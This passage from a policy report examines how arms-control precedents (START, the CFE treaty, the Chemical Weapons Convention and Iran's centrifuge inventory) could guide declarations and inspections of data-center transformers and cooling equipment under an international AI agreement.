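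| Medium-voltage switchgear | Good, though relays may need replacing | Good |
| Distribution transformers | Little change | Good, unless the site converts medium voltage directly to direct current |
| Low-voltage switchboards | Good | Poor in an 800-volt direct-current hall |
| Chillers | Usable after a service | Usable but often unnecessary |
| Coolant distribution units | Pumps and seals may need work | Uncertain |
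| Lead-acid batteries | Near the end of their life | Poor, if the new racks contain their own batteries |

The items that store best are also among the slowest to buy. A party could stockpile high-voltage transformers and breakers before the agreement takes effect, then wait to order cooling equipment until it knows which chips it will have. Procurement monitoring could then detect only the cooling orders.

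## How START counted weapons that already existed

When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, each already had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, some ready to fire and others in storage. Neither could have counted the other's existing weapons by watching its factories, so they agreed to declare what they had, let inspectors check the declarations, and report every later change.

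The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* set a main limit of 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers for each side and gave both sides seven years to reach it. The land-based missiles were in underground silos or on mobile launchers that traveled by road or rail, and the other missiles were on submarines.

### From a list to a running count

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the two sides had to exchange data on the number, type and location of their missiles, launchers and bombers before they signed the treaty. The memorandum also covered support equipment and related facilities. Its figures described each side's holdings on September 1, 1990. Using a single date keeps a missile that is moving between two bases from being counted twice or missed. The U.S. State Department's *Annex J to the MOU* gave each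 side 30 days after signature to provide diagrams of the sites that inspectors could visit.

START took effect only in December 1994, when the figures were more than four years old and the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the parties then exchanged updated data. Inspectors went to the listed facilities and compared the numbers and types of weapons there with the new figures. During these baseline inspections, neither side could hold exercises that sent its mobile missiles out of their bases, which made it harder to move weapons before inspectors arrived.

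From then on, each side had to notify the other of changes. START had 82 types of notification, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Governments sent them through permanently connected offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and the receiving side had to acknowledge each one within an hour. Inspectors could return to check the updated figures, visit new facilities, and make sure closed ones had not reopened.

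START had extra rules for mobile missiles because satellites can count silos, which don't move, but a missile on a truck can be somewhere else the next day. The treaty required a unique identifier on every missile for mobile launchers and let each side keep monitors permanently at the factories that made these missiles. American monitors lived near the Russian plant at Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gate.

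A missile began to count when it first left the factory. Missiles usually traveled in sealed canisters, so the treaty treated each canister as containing a missile from the time it left the plant where it was loaded. The canister stopped counting only after its owner launched the missile or removed it for destruction.

For mobile missiles, START measured every term in the stock equation, S(t) = S₀ + P(t) − R(t). The declaration gave the starting stock S₀, factory monitors counted the additions P(t), and inspectors confirmed the removals R(t). The rules for silo and submarine missiles were looser. No one monitored the factories that made them, and each party could destroy its own however it chose. The parties instead counted silos and submarine launch tubes, because a missile was of little use without one.

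None of these steps would have revealed a missile that a party left off the list and kept at an unlisted site. START allowed "suspect-site" inspections only to look for secret assembly of mobile missiles, and Annex J refers to these inspections at facilities already listed in the memorandum. Each side depended mainly on its own satellites and other intelligence to judge whether the list was complete. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that such national means provide most of the information the two countries use to verify arms agreements.

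The treaty made this intelligence work easier. It banned concealment that would impede the work, with exceptions for some normal practices at missile bases. Each side could also ask the other, up to seven times a year, to display some of its bombers or mobile launchers in the open, and the display had to begin within 12 hours. For road-mobile missiles, the owner had to open the shelter roofs and park the launchers beside the shelters or halfway out of them.

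### Missiles in storage

The limit of 1,600 applied only to deployed weapons. Each side also needed spares for tests and repairs, but a country with a large reserve could reload its launchers after firing its first missiles. It could also leave the treaty and quickly deploy the weapons it had in storage, which arms controllers call breakout.

START allowed spares but restricted where they could be kept and how quickly a country could use them. Each side could have up to 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers and 110 non-deployed mobile launchers. A silo base could keep either two spare missiles of each type with six sets of loading equipment, or four spares with two sets, so a base with more spares had less equipment for loading them. The treaty set no overall limit on stored missiles for silos or submarines.

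START allowed stored missiles only at certain kinds of declared sites, such as factories, repair shops and storage depots. Depots for land-based missiles generally had to be at least 100 kilometers from bases with the same type of missile. A move between sites could take no more than 30 days. The treaty also banned systems for rapid reloading.

New START, which replaced this treaty in 2011, handled reserves differently. It set limits of 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). It also set a limit of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The limit included non-deployed launchers to prevent breakout, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. But the New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* pointed out that the limit applied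 to launchers, so a country could apparently own any number of missiles if it kept them outside launchers. In effect, the negotiators had chosen to limit launchers, without which the missiles could not be used.

New START extended unique identifiers to all the missiles and heavy bombers it covered, but it ended permanent monitoring at factories. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year.

### After the data stopped

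In early 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications. In later reports, the State Department still judged that Russia had not gone far above the limits. For 2024, it concluded that Russia was probably close to the deployed warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this assessment came from national intelligence rather than inspections.

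New START expired on February 5, 2026. That month, the United States and Russia had no binding limits on their nuclear arsenals and no active talks on new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

Intelligence agencies could manage for a time without the data because they had years of earlier declarations and could still watch silos, submarines and bomber bases from above. A list of transformers would probably go out of date faster. Most of the equipment is harder to identify from above, and data centers are adding capacity quickly.

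### The tanks beyond the Urals

The closest precedent for a pre-agreement stockpile comes from a different treaty, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed on November 19, 1990. It limited tanks, artillery, armored combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. States had to destroy or convert anything above the limits, but the treaty did not cover equipment east of the Urals.

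Between January 1989 and the signing, the Soviet Union moved about 57,300 tanks, guns and armored vehicles across that line. It later gave the details in the Soviet Union's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991):

| | Tanks | Armored vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved east of the Urals | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 | 57,300 |
| Of which: to military units | 8,000 | 11,200 | 1,600 | 20,800 |
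| Of which: to storage | 8,400 | 4,700 | 16,400 | 29,500 |
| Of which: for replacement and repair | – | – | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Minimum to destroy or convert under the 1991 pledge | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 | 14,500 |

The move greatly reduced what the treaty could achieve. Lowenthal (1992) reports in *The CFE Treaty* that the number of Soviet items due for destruction or conversion fell from 74,000 in January 1990 to 18,840. The move did not violate the treaty, because no one had signed it yet.

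The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) attributes the transfers partly to cuts that Gorbachev had already announced and partly to agreements to withdraw from Eastern Europe, but it also concludes that the Soviet military wanted to avoid destroying the equipment. The committee thought the only practical way to prevent the transfers would have been to finish the negotiations sooner. Early purchases of transformers could be just as hard to interpret, since a company can have a real expansion plan and still want to avoid future controls.

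### How other governments noticed

American intelligence saw signs of the move more than a year before the signing. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) cites evidence that Moscow planned to store a significant number of tanks east of the Urals. Analysts had located most of the roughly 2,800 tanks withdrawn from Eastern Europe. They had also seen about 1,600 older tanks leave units in the western Soviet Union but could not account for most of those.

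Soviet officials described many of the transfers in October 1990, including in a letter from the foreign minister to the U.S. secretary of state. The full effect still surprised many delegates when the states exchanged data in Vienna on November 18, the day before the signing. Soviet holdings were far below the figures Moscow had given in July 1988. American officials told President Bush that the discrepancy was between 20,000 and 40,000 items, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From Treaty Signature to Ratification*. By January 1991, U.S. intelligence had reduced its estimate to 2,000–3,000.

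The explanation could account for nearly all of the drop in tanks. Soviet holdings west of the Urals fell from 41,580 in July 1988 to 20,694 in November 1990, a drop of 20,886. The transfers east account for 16,400 of these, and Soviet diplomats said that their country had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 others. That leaves fewer than 500 tanks unexplained. The explanation fits the figures for armored vehicles less well. Holdings fell by 28,452, but only 15,900 vehicles went east. Scrapping and changes in the definition of an armored vehicle might explain some of the rest.

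Other governments could make this comparison only because they had the 1988 figures. If the Soviet Union had first declared its holdings at signature, those governments would have had to rely on their own intelligence estimates to measure the change.

The transfers also reduced the number of inspections. The treaty based each state's quota on the number of military units and sites it declared itself, and the Soviet number fell from about 1,500 to under 1,000. During the first 120 days, a state had to accept inspections equal to 20% of its declared number, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*. The Soviet quota for this period dropped from about 300 to under 200. Under a similar rule in an AI agreement, a party would face fewer inspections if it left sites out of its declaration.

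### The 1991 settlement

A second dispute delayed ratification more. The Soviet Union had assigned some equipment west of the Urals, including 933 tanks and 1,080 guns, to naval infantry and coastal defense units, and argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. The other signatories rejected the argument, and in February 1991 the United States announced that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate.

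On June 14, 1991, the Soviet Union settled both disputes. In a legally binding statement, it agreed to count the naval equipment toward its limits and make equal cuts elsewhere. In a separate pledge on the equipment east of the Urals, which was only politically binding, it promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 items by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved. It also promised to report the location and number of the stored weapons once the treaty took effect, and to store tanks, armored vehicles and artillery separately, not in sets ready for military units, so that they would be harder to bring back quickly.

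Other states had no right to inspect this equipment. They had to watch the destruction by satellite, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*. Russia took over the pledge after the Soviet Union collapsed, but made slow progress and announced in late 1995 that it would miss the deadline because of the cost. According to the Federation's *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, a Russian general said the weapons posed no military threat because weather and neglect had made them effectively useless. In 1996 the other states accepted a new deadline of 2000, and Russia agreed to provide documents and let experts examine some of the equipment.

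The settlement therefore left the Soviet Union with about three quarters of what it had moved, and other states could not easily check what happened to the rest. Parties to an AI agreement cannot count on stockpiled equipment decaying, because a well-stored transformer can last for many years.

### What carries over to transformers and chillers

START's method suits large power transformers best. The world's data centers need the equivalent of about 3,000 units of 40 MVA each. That is more than START's limit of 1,600 deployed weapons for each side, but inspectors could still count the units one by one, helped by their serial numbers and weight. A common date for all declarations and a ban on movement during baseline inspections would work as well for transformers as for missiles.

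Distribution transformers are far more numerous, with probably tens of thousands in data centers alone. Their number is closer to the about 201,000 weapons that members of the conventional forces treaty declared in November 1990. Lowenthal concluded that no verification system could keep an exact tally of so many, which is why inspectors visited only a sample of sites.

Sampling works well against widespread false reporting. If inspectors visit a random fraction f of the declared sites, and k of the sites have false figures, the chance of visiting at least one of those k sites is about

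1 − (1 − f)^k

If inspectors visit 20% of declared sites at random, their chance of visiting at least one with false figures is 20% if there is one such site, 67% if there are five and 89% if there are ten. But these inspections would not reveal extra transformers kept in an undeclared warehouse, because the figures at the declared sites would be accurate.

START also depended on its weapons being distinctive. No hospital or factory has an innocent reason to own a long-range missile, so finding one outside the permitted places would be evidence of a violation. Finding a 2.5 MVA transformer or a 420-ton chiller in an ordinary warehouse would not be evidence by itself, because hospitals and factories buy this equipment too. Inspectors would have to know what the owner intended to do with it, or the rules would have to require declarations from many owners who have no connection with AI.

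Ownership is another difference. The missiles belonged to governments, whose armed forces kept central records and could be ordered to open their bases. Transformers and chillers have thousands of separate owners, and a government might need new laws to collect those owners' records. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide to that problem because it also covers private industry.

Factory monitoring would probably meet strong resistance. The United States wanted permanent monitors at the gates of tank and aircraft factories under the conventional forces treaty. Its NATO allies objected that this could reveal sensitive information and hurt their manufacturers in export markets, and the final treaty left the monitors out. Transformer makers also compete internationally. Monitors could easily count large power transformers leaving a factory, but there are many more of these factories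 than there were missile plants under START. Chiller factories would be even harder to monitor, because most chillers go to ordinary buildings.

START counted a missile when it left the factory, and inspectors could count equipment ordered before an agreement the same way. A transformer that left the factory after monitoring began would count as a new addition, even if the buyer had signed the contract years earlier.

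Satellites would help less than they did with missiles. They can photograph large transformers in outdoor substations and chillers on roofs, but not equipment inside a warehouse. Even when equipment is visible, an image may not show whether it serves a data center.

The Soviet transfers also show the danger of leaving territory outside an agreement. An AI agreement that covered each party's whole territory would avoid a boundary like the Urals, but a party could still send transformers to a state that had not joined. Negotiators could make such moves easier to notice by exchanging figures early in the talks, as the European states did in 1988. Before ratification, they would have more influence over a party whose figures had changed without explanation. The Soviet Union, for example, made its 1991 pledges while other governments were still refusing to ratify.

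## How the Chemical Weapons Convention accounts for old stocks and past transfers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, covers private industry as well as governments, because companies use many of the ingredients of chemical weapons to make plastics, inks and pesticides. States must declare and destroy all their chemical weapons, and companies must report, through their governments, on certain chemicals that they make or use for ordinary purposes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague collects the declarations and sends inspectors to check them.

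### The first declaration

OPCW's *Article III* gives a state 30 days after the convention takes effect for it to declare whether it has chemical weapons, where they are and how many there are. The state must also submit a general plan for destroying them. The convention opened for signature in January 1993, so the first members had more than four years to prepare their figures, or to hide weapons if any wanted to.

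OPCW's *A. Declarations*, part of the verification annex, specifies what a declaration must contain. The state gives the total quantity of each chemical and the coordinates of each storage site, with a diagram of the bunkers. For each site it lists the types and sizes of munitions, the number of each, and the weight of chemical inside. It must also declare empty munitions. A declaration of transformers could likewise count units still in crates the same as units in service.

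By the day it submits the declaration, the state must stop moving weapons out of storage, except to destroy them. Inspectors visit promptly to check the quantities, and can seal the stores so that nobody removes anything unnoticed during the count. Like START's baseline inspections, these visits cover only declared sites.

### Records back to 1946

States also have to declare some things they no longer have. They must list every chemical weapons factory on their territory since January 1, 1946, and laboratories and test sites used mainly to develop such weapons. They must also report any equipment for making chemical weapons that they sent to or received from others since that date, and any transfers of the weapons themselves that exceeded one tonne of a chemical in a year. The state names the supplier and recipient, the dates, and the current location as precisely as it can. If its records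 from before 1970 are incomplete, it reports what it has and explains the gaps.

This history helps inspectors to judge the declared stock. In the stock equation, the starting stock S₀ is whatever remains from earlier years:

S₀ = everything made or received − everything used, destroyed or given away

Suppose a state reports that it made 500 tonnes of an agent, fired 100 and destroyed 150. It should have 250 tonnes left, and if it declares only 200, inspectors can ask about the other 50. Inspectors can also check transfers, because the supplier and the recipient should both report the same shipment. For transformers, manufacturers' old sales records could supply the starting total, but parties would also need evidence of what they had scrapped or sold.

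The convention makes allowances for weapons that are hard to account for. It has separate rules for old chemical weapons, which were made before 1925, or between 1925 and 1946 if they are now too decayed to use. It also has rules for abandoned weapons, which one state left on another's territory after 1924 without the other state's consent. Both states must report abandoned weapons, and it would be useful for both states to report data center equipment that a foreign company owns. A state may leave out of its declaration any weapons that it buried on its territory before 1977 and has not dug up, or that it dumped at sea before 1985. Governments therefore don't have to search for every forgotten dump, but outsiders may find it hard to tell when a shell was buried.

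### Chemicals with civilian uses

The second set of rules sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, have few or no peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of both mustard agent and some inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which goes into plastics. The main thresholds in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official text with its annexes, are:

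| | A plant is declarable above | Period covered by the first declaration | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams a year for research laboratories | Existing facilities | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Previous three calendar years | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | Previous calendar year | 200 tonnes |
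| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Previous calendar year | 200 tonnes |

The three-year look-back for Schedule 2 chemicals covers plants that made, processed or consumed them, so a company can't avoid reporting by stopping production just before its country joins. After the first declaration, governments report every year. They also give national totals for imports and exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, which the OPCW can compare with other countries' figures. The figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as a shipment leaving in December and arriving in January.

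Under the Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on the Convention's schedules, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because water treatment plants and factories use so much of it, but a cylinder of chlorine that an army plans to drop on a town is a chemical weapon.

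### Why these rules suit transformers better

Negotiators could adapt much of this to electrical and cooling equipment, which also has mostly lawful buyers. Each member of the convention has to set up a national authority and pass laws that require companies to report to it. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) gives these authorities practical guidance on reporting. An annex on confidentiality protects business secrets. An AI agreement would need similar arrangements.

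Thresholds would exempt most hospitals and shops from reporting. The test of purpose and quantity would also help with cases such as 20 distribution transformers in an empty warehouse.

The convention's industrial declarations measure activity during a year, not the amount in storage. A company that bought 1,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical ten years ago and left it in a tank would not have to declare a plant. This weakness is small for chemicals that industry uses up quickly but large for transformers, which last much longer. An AI agreement that took effect in November 2027 and copied the convention's three-year look-back would cover purchases from 2024 to 2026. Purchases earlier in 2027 would appear only in the next annual report, and a transformer delivered in 2023 would never appear. A better model would combine the industrial thresholds with the full inventory that the convention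 requires for weapons.

The thresholds could also encourage companies to split production, because they apply to individual plants. A company with two plants that each made 20 tonnes of phosgene might not have to declare either. If an AI agreement had the same kind of rule, a party could avoid declaring a computing project by dividing it among a dozen small sites.

### Weapons that states left out

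At least three states had chemical weapons that were missing from their first declarations.

| | First declaration | Omission came to light | Delay | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Due May 1997 | November 2002 | 5½ years | A search for old weapons, by the government's account |
| Libya | Due March 2004 | November 2011 | More than 7½ years | A change of government |
| Syria | Filed October 2013 | From 2014, with a large find in May 2026 | Up to 12½ years | Samples, interviews and documents, then a change of government |

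Albania ratified the convention in 1994. In November 2002 it told the OPCW that it had found about 16 tons of mustard, lewisite and other agents in bulk containers, apparently bought by its former communist government, according to NTI, an American security organization. Arms Control Today reports that the government said it had found them while looking for hidden arms caches. But Albania's leaders may have known about the weapons all along and declared them only after the attacks of September 11, 2001 had increased foreign interest in such stocks.

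Photographs showed Chinese labels on some of Albania's canisters. Any supplier that later joined the convention should have declared the transfer if it had sent Albania more than a tonne of one agent in a year. There seems to be no public record that any state did, so either the check on past transfers failed or its result remained confidential. The system worked well once Albania had declared the stock. By July 2007 the country had destroyed 16,678 kilograms under inspection, according to Tirana Times (2007).

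Libya joined the convention in early 2004, after agreeing to give up its secret weapons programs, and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. NTI notes that the U.S. State Department had worked with Libya to make the declaration accurate. But after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the transitional government told the OPCW that the old regime had kept back other weapons. Inspectors went to Libya in January 2012 and confirmed the undeclared weapons, which included about 500 artillery shells filled with mustard. Libya finished destroying them in early 2014. Foreign advisers can help a government prepare a declaration, but they depend on what it chooses to show them.

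### How inspectors found the gaps in Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It gave provisional figures within days, submitted a full declaration on October 23, and then amended it several times, according to OPCW (2023). The declared program was about a third larger than outsiders had assumed, according to the title of The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*. A declaration can therefore be incomplete even if it exceeds foreign estimates.

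In April 2014 the OPCW set up a special team to resolve the inconsistencies. The team visited sites, took samples, and interviewed people from the weapons program. Syria had declared four chemical agents, but most samples contained compounds that it had not declared or inspectors did not expect, according to OPCW's *Conclusions on the Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic* (2016). Many of the government's explanations were not scientifically plausible. The team had few original documents and no access to the program's senior leaders, and its list of unresolved issues kept growing.

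By March 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times. The team's work had added a production facility, four research facilities, five agents and several thousand large munitions, according to OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Following Discussions Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2021). Inspectors had repeatedly found traces of nerve agents at one declared production site over seven years. They also interviewed 13 people about the site, and their accounts contradicted the government's.

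The largest gap was in the second term of the stock equation. Syria said it had used up or destroyed several hundred tonnes of agents, or thousands of munitions, before it joined the convention, and inspectors could not verify this. A party to an AI agreement could likewise claim it had scrapped its missing transformers years earlier. That claim would be harder to disprove, because an old transformer yard holds no residue showing where the units went.

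The Assad government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors visit sites that Syria had never declared. Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been involved in the program, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 sites and found chemical agents in buried barrels. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including the type of rocket fired at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

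Syria then declared another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents, and in August it destroyed 42 empty aerial bombs under inspection (Reuters, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026). In early November, inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

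Syria's new authorities have cooperated and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, but gaps remain. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could account for them. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible, partly because of Israeli airstrikes, according to Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Records and equipment can be lost during a war or a change of power, so even an honest new government may be unable to reconstruct what its predecessor owned.

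### Questions and challenge inspections

A member that doubts another's declaration can ask for clarification, and the other state has 10 days to reply. If the answer is inadequate, the first state can take the matter to the OPCW's Executive Council, which can demand more information and ask for a group of experts. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the state can request a special session of all members. In October 2021, 45 states used the 10-day procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the deadline, but its reply consisted mostly of questions to those states.

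Any member can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members, or 31 states, vote against it within 12 hours. Inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country. The host may then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter, and can cover equipment or limit access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

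There seems to be no public record of a challenge inspection as of late 2026. The accuser has to present evidence, which could reveal its intelligence sources. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state would look innocent and might respond by asking to inspect the accuser's military bases. In Syria, a challenge would have added little, since a special decision in 2013 already let inspectors visit sites that other members named. The obstacles there were a war and a government that withheld information.

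The five days between notice and access are a serious weakness for chemicals, which a team might move or neutralize in that time. This kind of inspection suits heavy equipment better, because a party would struggle to disconnect and remove a 40 MVA transformer within five days. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, the host must also start recording vehicles that leave the site. But the accuser would first need to know which site to name.

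### The record since 1997

In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the chemical weapons stocks that the convention's members had declared. Declared stocks worldwide had totalled 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). No other treaty has eliminated so much of an entire class of weapons under international inspection, and most of the stocks came from states that reported them without being caught first.

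The known omissions are tiny by weight. Albania's stock was about 0.02% of the total, and even 500 tonnes in Syria would be less than 1%. The record is much worse by state, because three of the eight members that have ever declared stockpiles left weapons out at first. Others may have done so undetected. Britain, for example, accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock. Russia denies it.

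The count by state is more useful for an AI agreement, since one party with one hidden site could do the harm. Syria used sarin again in 2017, long after its declared chemicals had left the country. When inspectors found the hidden munitions in 2026, the OPCW's director-general said that the old regime had "unsuccessfully attempted to mislead" his staff, as quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The attempt failed in that his staff never accepted the declaration as complete, but they could not make Syria correct it. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave the government 90 days to declare everything. When it did nothing, the members suspended some of its rights in the organization, but the weapons stayed hidden for another five years.

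## Drafting a declaration for electrical and cooling equipment

No arms agreement seems to have required states to declare their transformers or chillers, so negotiators would have few rules to copy. The closest precedents come from Iran and Iraq, where inspectors tried to track equipment that was not itself a weapon.

### Which equipment to list

A declaration limited to large power transformers would be short and easy to check, but it would miss any site small enough to use the local distribution network. A list of every transformer in a country could have tens of millions of entries, almost all irrelevant. The table shows one possible compromise.

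| Equipment | Possible rule | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | List every unit of 10 MVA or more | Few, heavy and individually tested at the factory | Most belong to utilities |
| Distribution transformers | List every unit at sites with more than 5 MVA in total | A site with 20,000 H100s needs 14–27 | Covers many factories and large hospitals |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | Give the number of line-ups at listed sites | Helps to confirm the site's capacity | Owners can rearrange and extend the panels |
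| Chillers | Give total cooling capacity at listed sites | Large plants are unusual in small buildings | Newer chips need few |
| Coolant distribution units | List every unit above 500 kW | Few buyers outside AI | Air-cooled sites don't use them |
| Generators and battery units | Leave out | Saves work for hospitals | Loses a useful clue about ordinary data centers |

If owners had to declare only transformers of 1 MVA or more, a 34 MVA site could run on 36 units of 950 kVA each and declare none of them. The rule for distribution transformers should therefore depend on the total capacity at a site, and an owner whose site is above the limit should list every transformer there, whatever its size.

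A limit of 5 MVA would still exempt a site with almost 3,000 H100s. It would also exempt each of the 12 sites in Parshall's example of a divided training run, because each needs only about 3.5 MVA. A second limit of 20 MVA on each owner's total equipment would cover those 12 sites if companies under common control had to combine their totals. Supermarket chains would exceed the second limit too, but the agreement could let them report a total for each store.

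In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make what they call a pessimistic assumption, that developers will be able to train large models across several data centers with little loss of efficiency. They conclude that rules must reach small data centers as well as large ones. Transformers are a poor tool for that because a declaration threshold low enough to include a site with 1,000 H100s would also cover a huge number of owners with no connection to AI. The chip register would therefore have to cover the smallest sites.

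Equipment in storage can have a lower limit, perhaps 2 MVA, because few hospitals or shops keep uninstalled transformers of that size. The limits also need regular review as chips become more efficient. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body change definitions without a formal amendment, unless the Executive Council objects, and the same process could apply to equipment limits.

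### Items, sites or megawatts

The simplest declaration would list data centers. Governments already know where most of the large ones are, and inspectors could visit them. But the list would not show how much equipment stood idle at each site, and it would leave out equipment stored in warehouses.

Megawatts relate more directly to computing. But a site's power could be stated as its average load, its peak load, the limit in its grid contract or the rating of its transformers, and an owner could choose whichever was lowest. Inspectors would also need meter readings over a long period to check any figure for load.

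Individual items are easier to check than a total capacity figure because inspectors can read each transformer's plate. The best choice is probably a list of items grouped by site, from which inspectors can work out the total capacity. Each entry would give the manufacturer, serial number, year, rating, voltages, owner and location, and whether the unit was in service, spare, in storage or waiting for disposal. Chillers could have a shorter entry, since inspectors would mainly want the site's total cooling capacity.

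### Iran's inventory of centrifuge parts

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal used this kind of item list. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a fast-turning cylinder called a rotor tube. Some designs join several tubes with flexible sections called bellows. Both parts are hard to make, and no centrifuge works without a rotor, so counting these parts is a good way to track how many centrifuges a country could have.

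The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which contains the text of the Iran nuclear deal, required Iran to give the IAEA an initial inventory of all rotor tubes and bellows, and then to report every change. The inventory included parts inside finished centrifuges, so Iran could not remove a centrifuge from the count by dismantling it. Inspectors could count and number the parts, and monitor them with cameras and seals. Iran also had to declare the machines that made the parts and the location of each machine. These measures were to last 20 years.

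The system worked at first. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2016) confirmed that all declared rotor tubes and bellows were under continuous monitoring, including those made since the deal took effect. Monitoring the deal and applying Iran's Additional Protocol cost the agency about €9.2 million a year. But the agency could vouch only for parts Iran had declared. Iran had made many of them in the previous decade, when inspectors had little access to its workshops, so whether the inventory was complete depended largely on Iran's honesty and on foreign intelligence.

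The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to reduce its cooperation a year later. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's monitoring measures altogether. The IAEA's cameras kept recording, but Iran withheld the recordings. In June 2022 Iran had the agency remove its equipment, including 27 cameras. The agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) warned that even if Iran handed over complete and accurate records, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming its inventory of centrifuges.

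One difficulty was that Iran had moved the production machines. It stopped making rotor tubes and bellows at a workshop in Karaj and set up another in Isfahan, where inspectors installed cameras in January 2022. Without the recordings, the IAEA (2022) could not confirm whether production there had begun. That April, Iran told the agency that it had moved the machines again. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2022) pointed out another difficulty, which was that no one outside Iran could tell whether newly installed centrifuges of two older types were newly made or came from storage.

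By September 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it would never be able to restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production and stocks, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Before Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites that June, inspectors knew of more than 20,000 installed centrifuges but not how many others existed. In June 2026 the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) could give no figure for the current inventory. As of November, Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed facilities, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

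An inventory of large transformers should be more likely to stay accurate through a break in monitoring than an inventory of centrifuge rotor tubes, which are light enough to carry. An inspector who returned to a substation after two years would probably find the same transformers and could compare their nameplates with factory records. Distribution transformers in storage are easier to remove, because a truck can take several at once, so inspectors might have to count them again after a break.

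### The cut-off date

The declaration needs an inventory date, on which all parties count the equipment they hold, however old it is. It also needs a cut-off date that sets how far back their purchase and shipment records must go. If negotiators announce the cut-off date in advance, buyers know how long they have to buy equipment before the records begin. Companies facing trade controls have often stocked up between the announcement of the controls and the date they took effect.

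| Control | Announced or adopted | Took effect | What the figures showed | When they appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. rule on chips for Huawei | May 2020 | September 2020 | Taiwan's exports reached a record of about $31 billion in August | Early September 2020 |
| Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking tools | March and June 2023 | July and September 2023 | China imported almost $5 billion of tools in June and July, about 70% more than a year before | Late August 2023 |
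| EU limits on HFC refrigerants | April 2014 | January 2015 | Bulk imports nearly doubled in 2014 | Late 2015 |

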